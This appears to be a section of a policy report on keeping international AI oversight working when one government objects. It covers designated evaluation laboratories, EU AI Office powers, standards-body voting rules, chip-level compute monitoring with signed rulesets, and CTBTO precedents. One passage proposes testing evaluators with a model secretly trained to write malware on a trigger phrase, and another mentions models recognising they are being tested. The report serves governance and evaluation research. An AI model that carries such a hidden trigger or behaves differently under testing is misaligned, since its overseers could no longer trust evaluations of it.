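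In 2018 the OPCW used this system after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Four laboratories confirmed the nerve agent that British scientists had identified. Russia's foreign minister then claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical that pointed away from Russia. The OPCW replied that its own staff had put that chemical into a control sample to check the laboratory's work. Because the other laboratories had analysed the evidence separately, the finding did not depend on trusting the Swiss or British result.

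The OPCW can also manage without any particular laboratory, because it has designated more than 20. Even if there were only six, each in a different country, and one government withdrew its laboratory, the director-general could send the samples to two of the other five the same day. Governments could stop the analysis by refusing to cooperate only if five of the six acted together.

### Designated laboratories for AI

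An AI testing body could copy most of the procedure. Its members would agree once on what an evaluator must be able to do. The director would then test candidates, publish a list of those that passed, and choose at least two for each new model, none of them in the developer's home country.

The proficiency test could use models with hidden abilities. The organisers might train a small model to write malicious software only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, then give candidates both that model and an ordinary one. A good evaluator would find the hidden ability in the first and report nothing unusual in the second. The mismatched mathematics scores in the Network's 2024 pilot suggest that even experienced teams would benefit from such a test.

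The EU has parts of such a system. It can keep a standing list of experts, and the European Commission has been working on qualification requirements for the outside evaluators that developers hire under the EU's voluntary code of practice. But the EU's rules for official evaluations do not require a scored proficiency test or a second team to check the first. The Commission could therefore act on a single appointed expert's result, and a developer that wanted to dispute it could point to the lack of these safeguards.

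The comparison with chemistry is limited because access to an AI model is easier to withdraw than a chemical sample. Once the OPCW's inspectors have a sample, they can seal it, divide it and fly it to another country, and the inspected government cannot take it back. An AI tester normally gets a connection to a model that stays on the developer's computers. If the developer closes the connection, all the designated laboratories lose access at once, however many there are.

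The developer could hand over a copy of the weights, which would be much closer to a chemical sample. But losing the weights of an advanced model may make them permanently available worldwide, a far wider effect than the local accident caused by losing a few drops of a nerve agent. Each additional laboratory with a copy increases that risk. A reasonable compromise would be for two teams from different countries to use one well-guarded facility, although the host government would then have some power over both.

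Results are also harder to compare in AI testing than in chemical testing. Chemists can use reference data to determine whether a sample contains a nerve agent, but one AI team may miss an ability that another finds with better prompts or more computing time. Two laboratories may therefore disagree even when both have reported honestly, so the body needs a rule for handling disagreements. It could send the model to a third team, or let the two teams examine each other's methods before it publishes anything.

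Finally, a chemical laboratory may not know where a sample came from, but AI testers will almost certainly recognise a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and their governments will know what they are testing. Separate teams protect against one biased laboratory, but they offer less protection when several governments depend on the same powerful ally.

### When the home state is outside the EU

Mistral, which develops AI models in France, would be a fairly easy case for the AI Office. If the Commission ordered the company to open a model for testing, the French government normally could not lawfully forbid it to comply, because EU law takes precedence over French law. France could lobby the Commission or go to court, and it might claim that the matter concerned national security, which is outside the AI Act's scope.

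An American developer could receive conflicting orders from the EU and the US. Suppose the European Commission orders OpenAI to give the Commission's testers access to a model by 1 March, and in February the US Commerce Department forbids the company to give any foreigner access, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. OpenAI would break American law by complying with the Commission's order and EU law by refusing. The EU could fine it up to 3% of its turnover, but people can go to prison for deliberately breaching American export controls, so the company would almost certainly obey the US government.

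The Commission could then take the model off the European market. This would cost the company money but would not give the testers what they wanted. It would also have much the same effect on European users as the American order, so it would put little pressure on a government that had already decided to keep the model from foreigners.

Some models may be outside the AI Office's authority from the start. The Future of Life Institute says the Act applies to developers anywhere, but only if they place a model on the EU market. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The AI Office could argue that once Europeans can buy Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model, the Act covers both. No court has decided such a question, and the argument would not help before Fable's release.

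Pre-deployment testing is uncertain for the same reason. Arab48 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. A developer that has not yet offered a model in Europe could reply that the Commission has no right to demand a test. The AI Office may therefore be able to order one only after release.

EU law helps more against an informal request of the kind the White House reportedly made in September. UK AISI could only remind the companies of a voluntary agreement. If the AI Office asked for access, a company could tell Washington that the law required it to comply and that refusing the AI Office would risk a large fine. The American government would then have to let the test go ahead or issue a formal order, which the company could challenge in court, and some officials might decide that the dispute was not worth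 it.

The AI Office did not test this with Mythos 5, because ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, negotiated access. The Commission could ask for a model's weights soon after release and run its own copy, if its secure environments are ready in time. An American order could block the transfer, but it could not switch off a copy the Commission already had. The AI Act protects the AI Office from a veto by any of the EU's 27 governments. For similar protection from the United States, the EU would need an American promise not to interfere, or would have to obtain the weights before Washington objected.

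## How can common evaluation standards survive an objection?

A published standard is easier to protect than a laboratory. A laboratory needs staff, power and models every day, but people can keep using a published test procedure without the objecting government's support. That government therefore has to act while experts are drafting the standard, when members vote on it, or when it needs revision. Revision matters more in AI than in most fields, because a test that separates strong models from weak ones this year may be too easy for all of them next year.

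### How ISO and IEC pass a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are the main global standards bodies. When *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* came out in 2024, their joint subcommittee on AI had published documents on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks. The paper found much less on how to measure what an advanced model can do.

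The members are national standards bodies, one for each country, with one vote each. Many of them are not part of a government. The American member, ANSI, is a private organisation, so the White House would have to persuade it to vote no.

In 2026 ISO and IEC put all their technical work under a single rulebook for the first time. The rulebook defines consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests" (ISO/IEC, 2026). The committee's leaders decide whether an objection amounts to such opposition. If it does not, they record it and carry on. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they may go ahead if they fail, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". When they are unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote can settle the matter. The OSCE defines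 consensus much more strictly.

The national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on the draft. If the committee changes its technical content afterwards, they vote again. Each time, the draft must meet two conditions:

- at least two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. A member therefore cannot simply object that a test is politically unwelcome, but a competent engineer can usually find a technical fault in a draft.

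Suppose 30 participating members vote on a standard for testing AI agents, and only the American member votes no. The draft passes, because 29 members support it and the 3% against is far below a quarter. The American member would need seven allies to defeat it. Eight votes against would be 27% of the total, which is enough to defeat the draft even if the other 22 members, more than two thirds, vote in favour. If ten members abstained, the American member would need only five allies.

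The 22 supporters would still be enough to publish the defeated draft as a *technical specification*, a lower-ranking document that requires two thirds in favour but has no separate limit on votes against.

An objector may do better by delaying a draft than by voting against it. Two participating members who disagree with the plan to move a draft forward can force the committee to discuss it at a meeting. ISO and IEC also automatically cancel any project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The deadline discourages committees from working slowly, but opponents could also use it to end a project by stalling until it passes.

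A company can obstruct a standard too. If a draft requires a patented method, the committee must ask the patent's owner to promise licences on reasonable terms. If the owner refuses, the committee needs permission from the organisation's governing board to include the method. A developer could refuse in order to keep its own testing technique out of a standard, perhaps at its government's request.

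A lone objector cannot remove a published standard, because withdrawal takes a committee decision. The committee must review a new standard within five years and can then confirm it for up to 12 years at a time. But a revised text must pass the same votes as a new one, so the eight opponents in the example could keep a test in place after newer models have made it outdated.

### How CEN and CENELEC count votes

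The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, each have 34 national members, including some from outside the EU, such as Britain and Türkiye. Under the rules of CEN-CENELEC (2026), a large country's vote counts for more than a small one's. A CEN standard needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. A CENELEC standard needs a simple majority of members and 71% of the weighted votes, which range from 3 for Malta to 29 for Germany.

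If the European Commission has requested the standard, the staff count the votes of all members, then separately count those of the 29 members in the European Economic Area (EEA), here the EU countries, Norway and Iceland. A draft that passes the EEA count succeeds even if it fails the full count. If it passes only the full count and the technical board cannot agree what to do, the EEA members decide by weighted vote. These separate rules, which CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* traces to a 2022 EU regulation, prevent members outside the EEA from blocking a standard that the EU wants for its own laws.

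Suppose Germany alone votes against a CEN standard that the Commission has requested. The other members have 86.7% of the total population and 81.7% of the EEA's, so the standard passes both counts. If France joins Germany, the two have a third of the EEA's population, but blocking the standard takes more than 35%. They could block it with one more country at least as populous as Austria.

If Germany's allies are Britain and Türkiye instead, the three have 38% of the total population and defeat the draft in the full count. The draft still passes the EEA count, where Germany is the only objector. The German body must then adopt the standard, but the British and Turkish bodies do not have to.

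| Vote | Result if one large member votes no | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, 30 members voting | Passes, 29 to 1 | 8 members |
| CEN, EEA count | Passes with 81.7% of the population | 3 members |
| CENELEC, EEA count | Passes with 91.3% of the weighted votes | 4 members |

An outvoted EEA member has to publish the new standard as its own national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it, normally within six months. Members also accept a *standstill* while the standard is being developed, so they may not issue rival national standards on the same subject without permission. This keeps an objector from undermining the project with a competing text. But if the project stalls, the other members have to wait too, unless the technical board lifts the standstill. In the meantime, members can adopt an ISO or IEC standard unchanged, as long as no European standard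 exists.

### The late standards for the AI Act

The AI Act relies on European standards to explain how makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, can meet its requirements. A company that follows an officially recognised standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means regulators assume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request for these standards in 2023, according to the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

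The first standard appeared three years later, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work, and does not measure what a model can do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard before giving it legal effect. This standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

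Other drafts were still well behind. The risk management draft went out for public comment and a first vote only in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)). The cybersecurity draft went out the same month, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) forecasts its publication in January 2027. The draft on the logs an AI system keeps of its own operation reached this stage more than 15 months after its due date, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) forecasts its publication in May 2027.

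CEN and CENELEC had already taken what they called exceptional measures in October 2025, hoping to finish the standards by the end of 2026. They asked the committee to let a small group of experts complete six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed that a draft could skip the second, formal vote if it passed the first. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that the committee would deal with any comments from the first vote in the next version of the standard. Ordinarily, a committee can skip the second vote only if it has accepted no technical changes.

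These measures remove one chance to block a standard, but a critic with a good point may have to wait for the next edition. CEN and CENELEC replied that working groups would still see each draft and that the public comment stage would stay open to everyone. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) came out on 27 November, more than a year after the measures, and suggests that concerns about openness persisted.

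The delay in the standards also held up the law. The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) attributes this to the missing standards and to slow preparations in some member states. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that standards had to be ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Nothing suggests that a single government caused the delay, but an opponent of a law that depends on standards could gain more by slowing the committee that writes them than by fighting the law.

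### A fallback if the standard does not arrive

If a standards committee stalls, Article 41 of the AI Act can allow the European Commission to write *common specifications*, technical rules that take the place of a missing standard. The Commission can do this only if it has asked the standards bodies for a standard and they have refused, missed the deadline, ignored the request's terms or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no recognised standard on the subject, and none expected within a reasonable period.

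The Commission consults an advisory forum and submits its draft specifications to the same committee of member states that votes on its other detailed rules. A company that follows the specifications is presumed to conform, just as if it had followed a standard. A company may use another method if it can justify that the method is at least equivalent. A government that finds the specifications inadequate can send a detailed explanation, but the Commission decides whether to change them. Once the Commission recognises a proper standard, it must repeal the specifications that overlap with it.

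Article 41 applies to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, so the Commission could use it to set common specifications for model evaluations if it had requested a standard and not received one. It does not appear to have done so yet. A recital in the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), describes common specifications as an "exceptional fall back solution" and says the Commission should consider whether a standard is delayed because it is technically complex.

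The Digital Omnibus left Article 41 unchanged but amended the provisions around it. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) lets some manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they follow either recognised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For AI in machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) gives existing standards a role until AI standards or common specifications are ready. The EU is also negotiating rules on common specifications for seven other laws (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

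Other bodies could use the same design, giving one group a task and a deadline and letting a second group write a temporary text if the first missed the deadline. Blocking the first group would then change only who wrote the text, so an objector might prefer to stay and negotiate. For example, the Network could give its members nine months to agree on a method for testing AI agents. If they failed, three institutes named beforehand would publish an interim method, which would lapse when the members agreed on another.

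This works only if the objector cannot block the second group too. The EU largely meets that condition. National standards bodies vote on the standard, but governments need a qualified majority to be sure of stopping the Commission's version. The deadline also has to be firm. Article 41 allows the fallback only if no standard is likely "within a reasonable period", so a committee that keeps promising a draft in a few months might delay the fallback for a long time.

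### The Network's best-practice document

The Network's institutes were able to agree on NAAIMES, their July 2026 guidance on automated evaluation, partly because its subject was narrow. The guidance doesn't cover AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, how to build new tests, or how to measure a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. It also leaves out studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, which are one way to find out whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

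Under the guidance, evaluators should score every model by the same criteria but may word the questions differently for each to find out the most it can do. When a second model grades the answers, people should check a sample of its grades. Evaluators should also keep full logs and look for cheating, such as a model finding the solutions online.

The guidance does not settle whether a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice. It also leaves open how to measure whether a model has recognised that it is being tested if its output does not mention this.

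Members can publish on such questions separately, and three did. According to the AI Security Institute, Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system in realistic conditions, not just the model. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they work, but withhold material such as test data on biological weapons. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to first identify which results would change a decision, and to start with light tests.

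If one government refused to discuss agents, the others could publish a method under their own names. It would carry less weight than a text endorsed by every member, but other evaluators could start using it immediately.

The Network's common text also depends on American work, because it repeatedly refers readers to NIST's guide AI 800-2 for details it leaves out. If the US government withdrew or rewrote that guide, parts of the common text would be harder to follow. The other members could protect themselves by keeping a copy of the version they relied on and moving the essential details into their own text.

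### Open licences and rival versions

Evaluators working from written guidance still have to program the test themselves, which is how the mismatched scores in the Network's 2024 pilot arose. In its guidance, the Network recommends using shared software for this step and names UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Both have open licences, which let anyone copy, change and redistribute the code. If the British government stopped maintaining Inspect, the Japanese institute could continue developing the latest version without asking permission.

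ISO and IEC standards are harder to continue in this way. The two organisations own the copyright in their drafts and finished standards, and sell most of the standards to fund their work. National members can republish a standard, but a group of testing institutes would need permission to take over a failed draft.

Contributors keep the rights to their own original material, so the institutes could write a test method and publish it under an open licence before offering it to ISO and IEC. The committee can adopt an outside document as a *publicly available specification* by a simple majority, which is 16 votes if 30 members vote. Such a specification lasts at most six years unless the committee turns it into another kind of document. If the committee rejected the method, the institutes would still have their own version. This route would also combine the speed of a small group with the legitimacy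 of a global one. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates the institutes' own countries high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and the global committee high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise.

The code can be public, but the test questions often can't be, because a model that has seen them during training may score higher than its abilities warrant. The Network's guidance therefore suggests keeping the questions or answers private. The institute that holds them can then block the test by withholding them. Several institutes in different countries could each keep a full set, but this would increase the risk of a leak.

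Open licences also make it easy to create rival versions. If the Network split over a test and each side kept its own version, a developer might have to run both, or might report only the version on which its model did better. ISO and IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject, while CEN and CENELEC make their members withdraw national standards that conflict with a European one. The European rule saves companies from choosing between versions, but it gives objectors more reason to block the single standard.

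Clear labels would reduce the confusion. The Network's guidance recommends numbering each version of a test, with a new main number whenever the design changes significantly, so that readers can trace a score to the version that produced it. Two groups that had adopted different versions of a test could also run both on the same downloadable models and publish the results side by side. Readers would then know roughly how scores on the two versions compare, although the evaluators would have to repeat the exercise as the tests and models changed.

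## How could compute monitoring continue if one state refuses to approve it?

Compute monitoring can continue after one state refuses to approve it if the existing rules stay in force until governments agree on new ones. No such system exists for AI chips yet. Two detailed proposals from 2025 handle a refusal differently. The network that detects nuclear tests has operated for decades under a treaty that has never taken effect.

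### What monitors would check

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international register of AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking machines. Inspectors would visit a random sample to check that the register was accurate. Consumer chips, such as those in gaming computers, could probably be left out.

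*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes specific limits for a much stricter system. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft treaty would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Developers would need approval to train a model with more than 10^22 computing operations and could not use more than 10^24. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the higher one. Monitors could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to check that the owner had described them correctly.

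Limits like these go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If governments left the 10^24 limit unchanged for two years, developers could then lawfully train a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10^24 operations at the start. A single invention can have a similar effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

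Governments may also want to loosen a limit if an AI ability they feared turns out to be harmless, and engineers will need to fix faults in the monitoring software. A government that can block every update can therefore weaken the monitoring just by withholding approval.

### Chips that carry their own rules

Aarne and Petrie propose putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing. This *guarantee processor* could report what the chip had computed or stop any work that broke the rules. For example, it might prevent the chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. The rules would be software, so governments could change them after the chip had been sold.

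A small group of *approvers*, probably major powers or blocs, would control changes to the rules. Each approver would have a secret digital key for signing updates. The manufacturer would build the matching public keys into every guarantee processor to check the signatures, and the processor would install new rules only if all the approvers had signed them. Smaller states could share a single approver's key.

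Each version of the rules would also expire, for example three months after its release. If the chip's owner had not installed a valid version by then, the chip would lock, so owners would have a strong reason to keep up to date. The first versions might last only a month so that engineers could correct early mistakes quickly.

If the rules expired unless every approver signed a renewal, any one approver could shut down every chip in the system by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules but not change them.

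A government that turned against the system could not change the rules on the chips it already had. If it had its own chip factories, it could start making chips without the guarantee processor, but replacing its existing chips would take time, and other governments could respond in the meantime. Governments would also have to keep negotiating which new chips must have the processor, because the signatures don't determine that.

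### An example with three approvers

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and the European Union, and version 1 of the rules expires on 31 March. In February, testers find that models below the training limit can carry out serious cyberattacks. The United States and the EU sign version 2, which has a lower limit, but China refuses, so no chip can install it. On 30 March the United States and the EU extend version 1 until 30 June, and chips in all three places keep running. China can block version 2 again in June, but it cannot shut the system down.

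If the EU also refuses to sign anything, the United States cannot extend version 1 alone, and every chip locks on 31 March, including those in Europe and China. Two approvers could threaten such a lockout to win concessions from the third, and the threat would be most credible from governments with few AI chips of their own.

Requiring fewer signatures for an extension makes it harder for one government to extract concessions by refusing to sign, but easier for one to evade new rules. Suppose all three approvers sign version 2, but one signature is enough to extend version 1. One government could secretly extend version 1 for some of its own chips and gain an advantage while everyone else followed the stricter rules in version 2.

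| Signatures needed to extend | Who can lock the chips by refusing | Who can keep old rules alive by signing |
|---|---|---|
| One | All three together | Any one approver |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Any one approver | All three together |

With three approvers, the number needed to lock the chips and the number needed to extend the rules add up to four, so any change that makes one abuse harder makes the other easier. Adding approvers helps with both, since with five approvers and a threshold of three, either abuse would take three governments. But each new approver can also veto new rules, so the rules can only be as strict as the most risk-tolerant government will accept, and a larger group is more likely to include a very risk-tolerant one.

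A majority extension does not help a system with only two approvers, because a majority of two is both of them. If the United States and China founded such a system alone, they would have to let either one lock the chips or let either one prolong the old rules. They would need a third approver to avoid that choice.

Aarne and Petrie suggest technical protections that might make a low signature threshold safer. Chips could report which version they were running, and each government's signing device could number its signatures so that it could not approve two conflicting versions for the same period. If this worked, a single signature might be enough to keep the system running safely, but the details need more research.

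### A baseline if everything lapses

A chip could switch to a permanent *baseline ruleset* when its rules expired, instead of locking. This ruleset would be stricter than the normal rules but would always allow small computations, and perhaps the use of models the authorities had already found safe. In the three-approver example, China and the EU could then stop American companies from training new frontier models, but a hospital could keep using an approved one.

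Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because no later majority could take away the uses it guarantees. A lapse in the rules would then do much less damage, which could even make extensions unnecessary. But a government would also have less to lose by letting the rules lapse on purpose, and major powers would probably not accept an indefinite halt to their frontier research. A baseline would also be very hard to build into the first generation of these chips.

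### Should a supermajority be able to change the rules?

Even with extensions and a baseline, each approver has a formal veto over new rules. A supermajority, such as two thirds of the votes, could adopt them instead, but Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to reject this unless each has enough votes to block a change alone, as the United States does in the IMF. Otherwise, the other states could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip or model used mainly in one country, out of political hostility or to make that country share its technology. Nobody knows how to write a technical test that would reliably rule out such discrimination.

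Governments have more reason to fear being outvoted on chips than on most international decisions. When the OPCW's members voted to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, the Syrian government could still keep the investigators out. If the rules were built into its chips, an outvoted government would have much less room to resist. Powerful states will therefore want a formal veto more as the technology makes it harder to resist decisions in practice.

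An advantage of supermajority voting is that the other states could restrain one that was becoming dangerously powerful. Aarne and Petrie think governments might accept this if they were uncertain enough about which of them would be outvoted, but the United States and China can probably guess which governments those would be.

One could also argue for letting any approver stop the system. Advanced AI could affect everyone and might threaten human survival, so perhaps companies should develop it only while all the major powers consent. On this view, a lockdown is a legitimate pause in development. It would be easier to defend if it applied only to chips used for AI research, while chips running existing services continued under the baseline.

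The main objection is that a government could demand something unrelated, such as a trade concession, in return for its signature. The danger would be greater if that government had already freed its own chips from the rules, because it could then disable everyone else's without losing its own.

Who benefits from a veto over new rules also depends on the existing rules. If they are permissive, a veto helps the government that wants fewer restrictions. Aarne and Petrie describe an alternative that might follow a major AI accident, in which governments first ban all large computations and then agree on exceptions. Vetoing an exception would then leave the ban in place.

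### Monitoring without locks

Governments could also use the guarantee processor only to report on a chip's work, never to stop it. Then no chips would lock if a state refused to sign. A state that stopped reporting would alarm the others, but their own chips would keep running and reporting for as long as those governments wanted.

Aarne and Petrie think this kind of agreement would probably be more stable, and use a simple model of two rival powers to explain why. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each power, and winning an AI race is worth *W*. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and otherwise the first power to break the agreement wins with probability *p*. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth *W* × (1 − *d*) × *p*, and a power should stay in the agreement if this is less than 1.

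If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, breaking the agreement is worth 1.35*p*, where *p* is the chance of winning, so a power should stay unless that chance is above 74%. If *W* is 2, the threshold drops to 56%. Reporting helps to keep *p* near one half, because the other side can respond as soon as the reports stop. With locks, one side might remain bound by the rules for some time after its rival had escaped them.

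These inputs are guesses, and the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a global catastrophe. Governments that thought defeat was survivable would be more tempted to race. The model also leaves out the main advantage of locks, which is that they stop a government from abandoning the rules overnight.

### A draft treaty with a veto for each great power

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues assigns day-to-day monitoring to a technical body under an Executive Council. At first, the Council would have only two members, the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. Both would have to consent to inspections of suspected secret sites. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve every training run above 10^22 operations in writing, so an inspector from either country could stop a project run by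 a company from the other.

Scher and colleagues defend this mainly by arguing that no agreement would work without both countries, and that strong states will join only if the treaty suits their security and economic interests. They also argue that a small Council can change the treaty faster than a large one, and that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. They intend the veto over the technical body to stop overzealous officials from imposing needless restrictions. The argument about speed is the weakest, because two rivals can easily deadlock and the draft has no third member to break the deadlock.

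The draft lets the technical body's Director-General act before the Council agrees if delay would create a security risk. The Director-General can change the training limits, the size of cluster that owners must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. Each change expires after 30 days unless the Council approves it. For example, the Director-General might halve the 10^24 training limit on 1 March because a new training method has made smaller runs dangerous. Developers would have to comply at once, but the old limit would return at the end of the month if either the United States or China withheld approval.

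This is useful in an emergency because the new limit applies while the governments argue. But Article III of the draft, which sets out the procedure, does not settle whether the Director-General could impose the same change again after a veto. If that is allowed, a determined Director-General could keep a rejected rule in force month after month, whereas an objector would otherwise have to wait only 30 days.

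The treaty's existing limits have no expiry date, so neither power could end them by refusing to renew. This protects a two-member system better than Aarne and Petrie's majority extension would. But the Council must agree on the budget and on a Director-General every four years, and Article III has no provision for carrying over the old budget or keeping the incumbent in office. Either power could therefore leave the technical body without funds or a head.

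As a partial backup, the United States and China would each run their own verification programme using satellites and other intelligence, so each could still monitor the other from a distance if the technical body stalled. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. A country could also leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it is hard to imagine either power doing that.

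### How far the technology has got

Chips with jointly signed rules are still a proposal. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the necessary mechanisms since a 2024 study. They thought versions secure enough for use between rival states would take another two to five years to develop, until between late 2027 and late 2030, though weaker versions might be ready within months. Producing new chips with these mechanisms might then take about four years, by the 2024 study's estimate. Scher and colleagues thought adding them to old chips could take only one to two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

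Aarne and Petrie point to existing open-source designs for security processors, which outsiders can examine for hidden weaknesses. The protective casing is harder to verify, because engineers cannot prove its security mathematically as they sometimes can with software. Rival powers would also have to trust the same design. One solution is to install a processor from each side and lock the chip if the two disagree.

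Writing the rules may be as hard as building the processor. A chip can count the operations in a training run, but the same computation may be harmless or dangerous depending on what someone does with the result. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect both automatic limits and test results that people would have to review.

Until secure chips are available, Scher and colleagues would either give inspectors continuous access to data centres or have the chips switched off. A government could block this monitoring by refusing to let the inspectors in, whatever the voting rules were.

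### The nuclear test ban's monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect. By August 2025, 178 states had ratified it, including 35 of the 44, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

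The monitoring went ahead anyway. A commission in Vienna, usually called CTBTO after the organisation it is preparing to become, runs a network that detects tremors, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 of 321 planned stations and 14 of 16 laboratories as certified. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*.

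The legal basis is CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), which the treaty's signatories adopted. It lets the commission operate the network provisionally, make agreements with governments and collect contributions from members. If members cannot reach consensus, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours to seek a compromise. Two thirds of those present and voting can then decide. If all 187 members voted, it would take 63 no votes to block a decision.

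The commission continues until the end of the treaty's first conference, which cannot meet before the treaty takes effect. A government that holds up the treaty therefore keeps the commission in existence. Some of these governments also help with the monitoring. The CTBTO reported that China got another station certified in 2025 and that, as of April 2026, the United States was close to completing its share of the network.

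The holdouts have still blocked important inspections. The CTBTO can detect a suspicious explosion, but it cannot send inspectors to the site until the treaty is in force.

Governments could likewise set up an AI commission on the day they signed a treaty. It could build the chip register and collect declarations while parliaments considered ratification, but compulsory inspections would wait. CTBTO's staff started in March 1997 and its network is still incomplete, though the physics of a nuclear explosion has not changed since then. An AI commission would have to work much faster because a limit on AI training can be out of date within a year or two.

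The CTBTO also depends heavily on the 89 countries that host its stations and laboratories. Only 50 of them have signed agreements on matters such as customs and taxes on equipment, and 42 of these agreements are in force. The hosts pay to run the auxiliary seismic stations, which make up 120 of the 321 planned stations.

In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile-testing site released radiation, and five of CTBTO's monitoring stations in Russia then stopped sending data. *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) reports that Russia first blamed a communications fault. Its deputy foreign minister later said that sharing the data was voluntary and, according to the South China Morning Post, that the accident was not a matter for CTBTO. Two of the stations were back online by 23 August. Outside experts thought Russia had switched the stations off deliberately,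 but it had no binding duty to keep them on because the test-ban treaty was not in force.

Stations in other countries can often make up for a missing one, because tremors and radioactive gases cross borders. North Korea hosts no stations, and the network detected its nuclear tests from outside. Making up for missing stations was harder in 2019, because the CTBTO's model showed the radioactive cloud staying almost entirely over Russia. An AI training run would be even harder to observe from abroad. Satellites can find the largest data centres and roughly indicate how much power they use, but they cannot show what the chips are computing.

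## What if the objecting government is the host, the funder or the supplier?

When Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data in 2019, the CTBTO's members could not restore the data by vote, because the stations were on Russian territory. A government that controls a shared body's money or equipment has the same kind of practical veto. The main defence is to make sure the body can replace whatever one government provides before the loss forces it to stop work.

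### What a headquarters agreement protects

A *headquarters agreement* is a treaty between an international organisation and the state where it is based. Under a typical agreement, the host's police may not enter the premises without the organisation's permission. Local courts may not hear cases against the organisation or seize its property unless it waives its immunity. The host's officials may not search its archives, including electronic files, or prosecute its staff for what they do in their jobs.

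A testing body would need all these protections. Without them, a developer could ask a local court to stop a damaging report, or the police could seize the test questions. UK AISI has no such protection from the British government because it is part of that government.

A treaty is a safer basis for immunity than the host's ordinary law. The United States gives many international organisations immunity under a 1945 statute, but in 2019 its Supreme Court ruled that this immunity is no greater than that of foreign governments, which can be sued over some commercial activities. Organisations that had relied on the statute alone therefore had less protection than they had thought.

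Even a good treaty does not always stop a host government from keeping people out. The UN's 1947 agreement with the United States bars American authorities from obstructing delegates travelling to UN headquarters, but the United States refused visas to Yasser Arafat in 1988 and to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, in 2025. The General Assembly voted to let Abbas speak by video, but a visiting evaluator who has to work inside a secure facility could not take part remotely.

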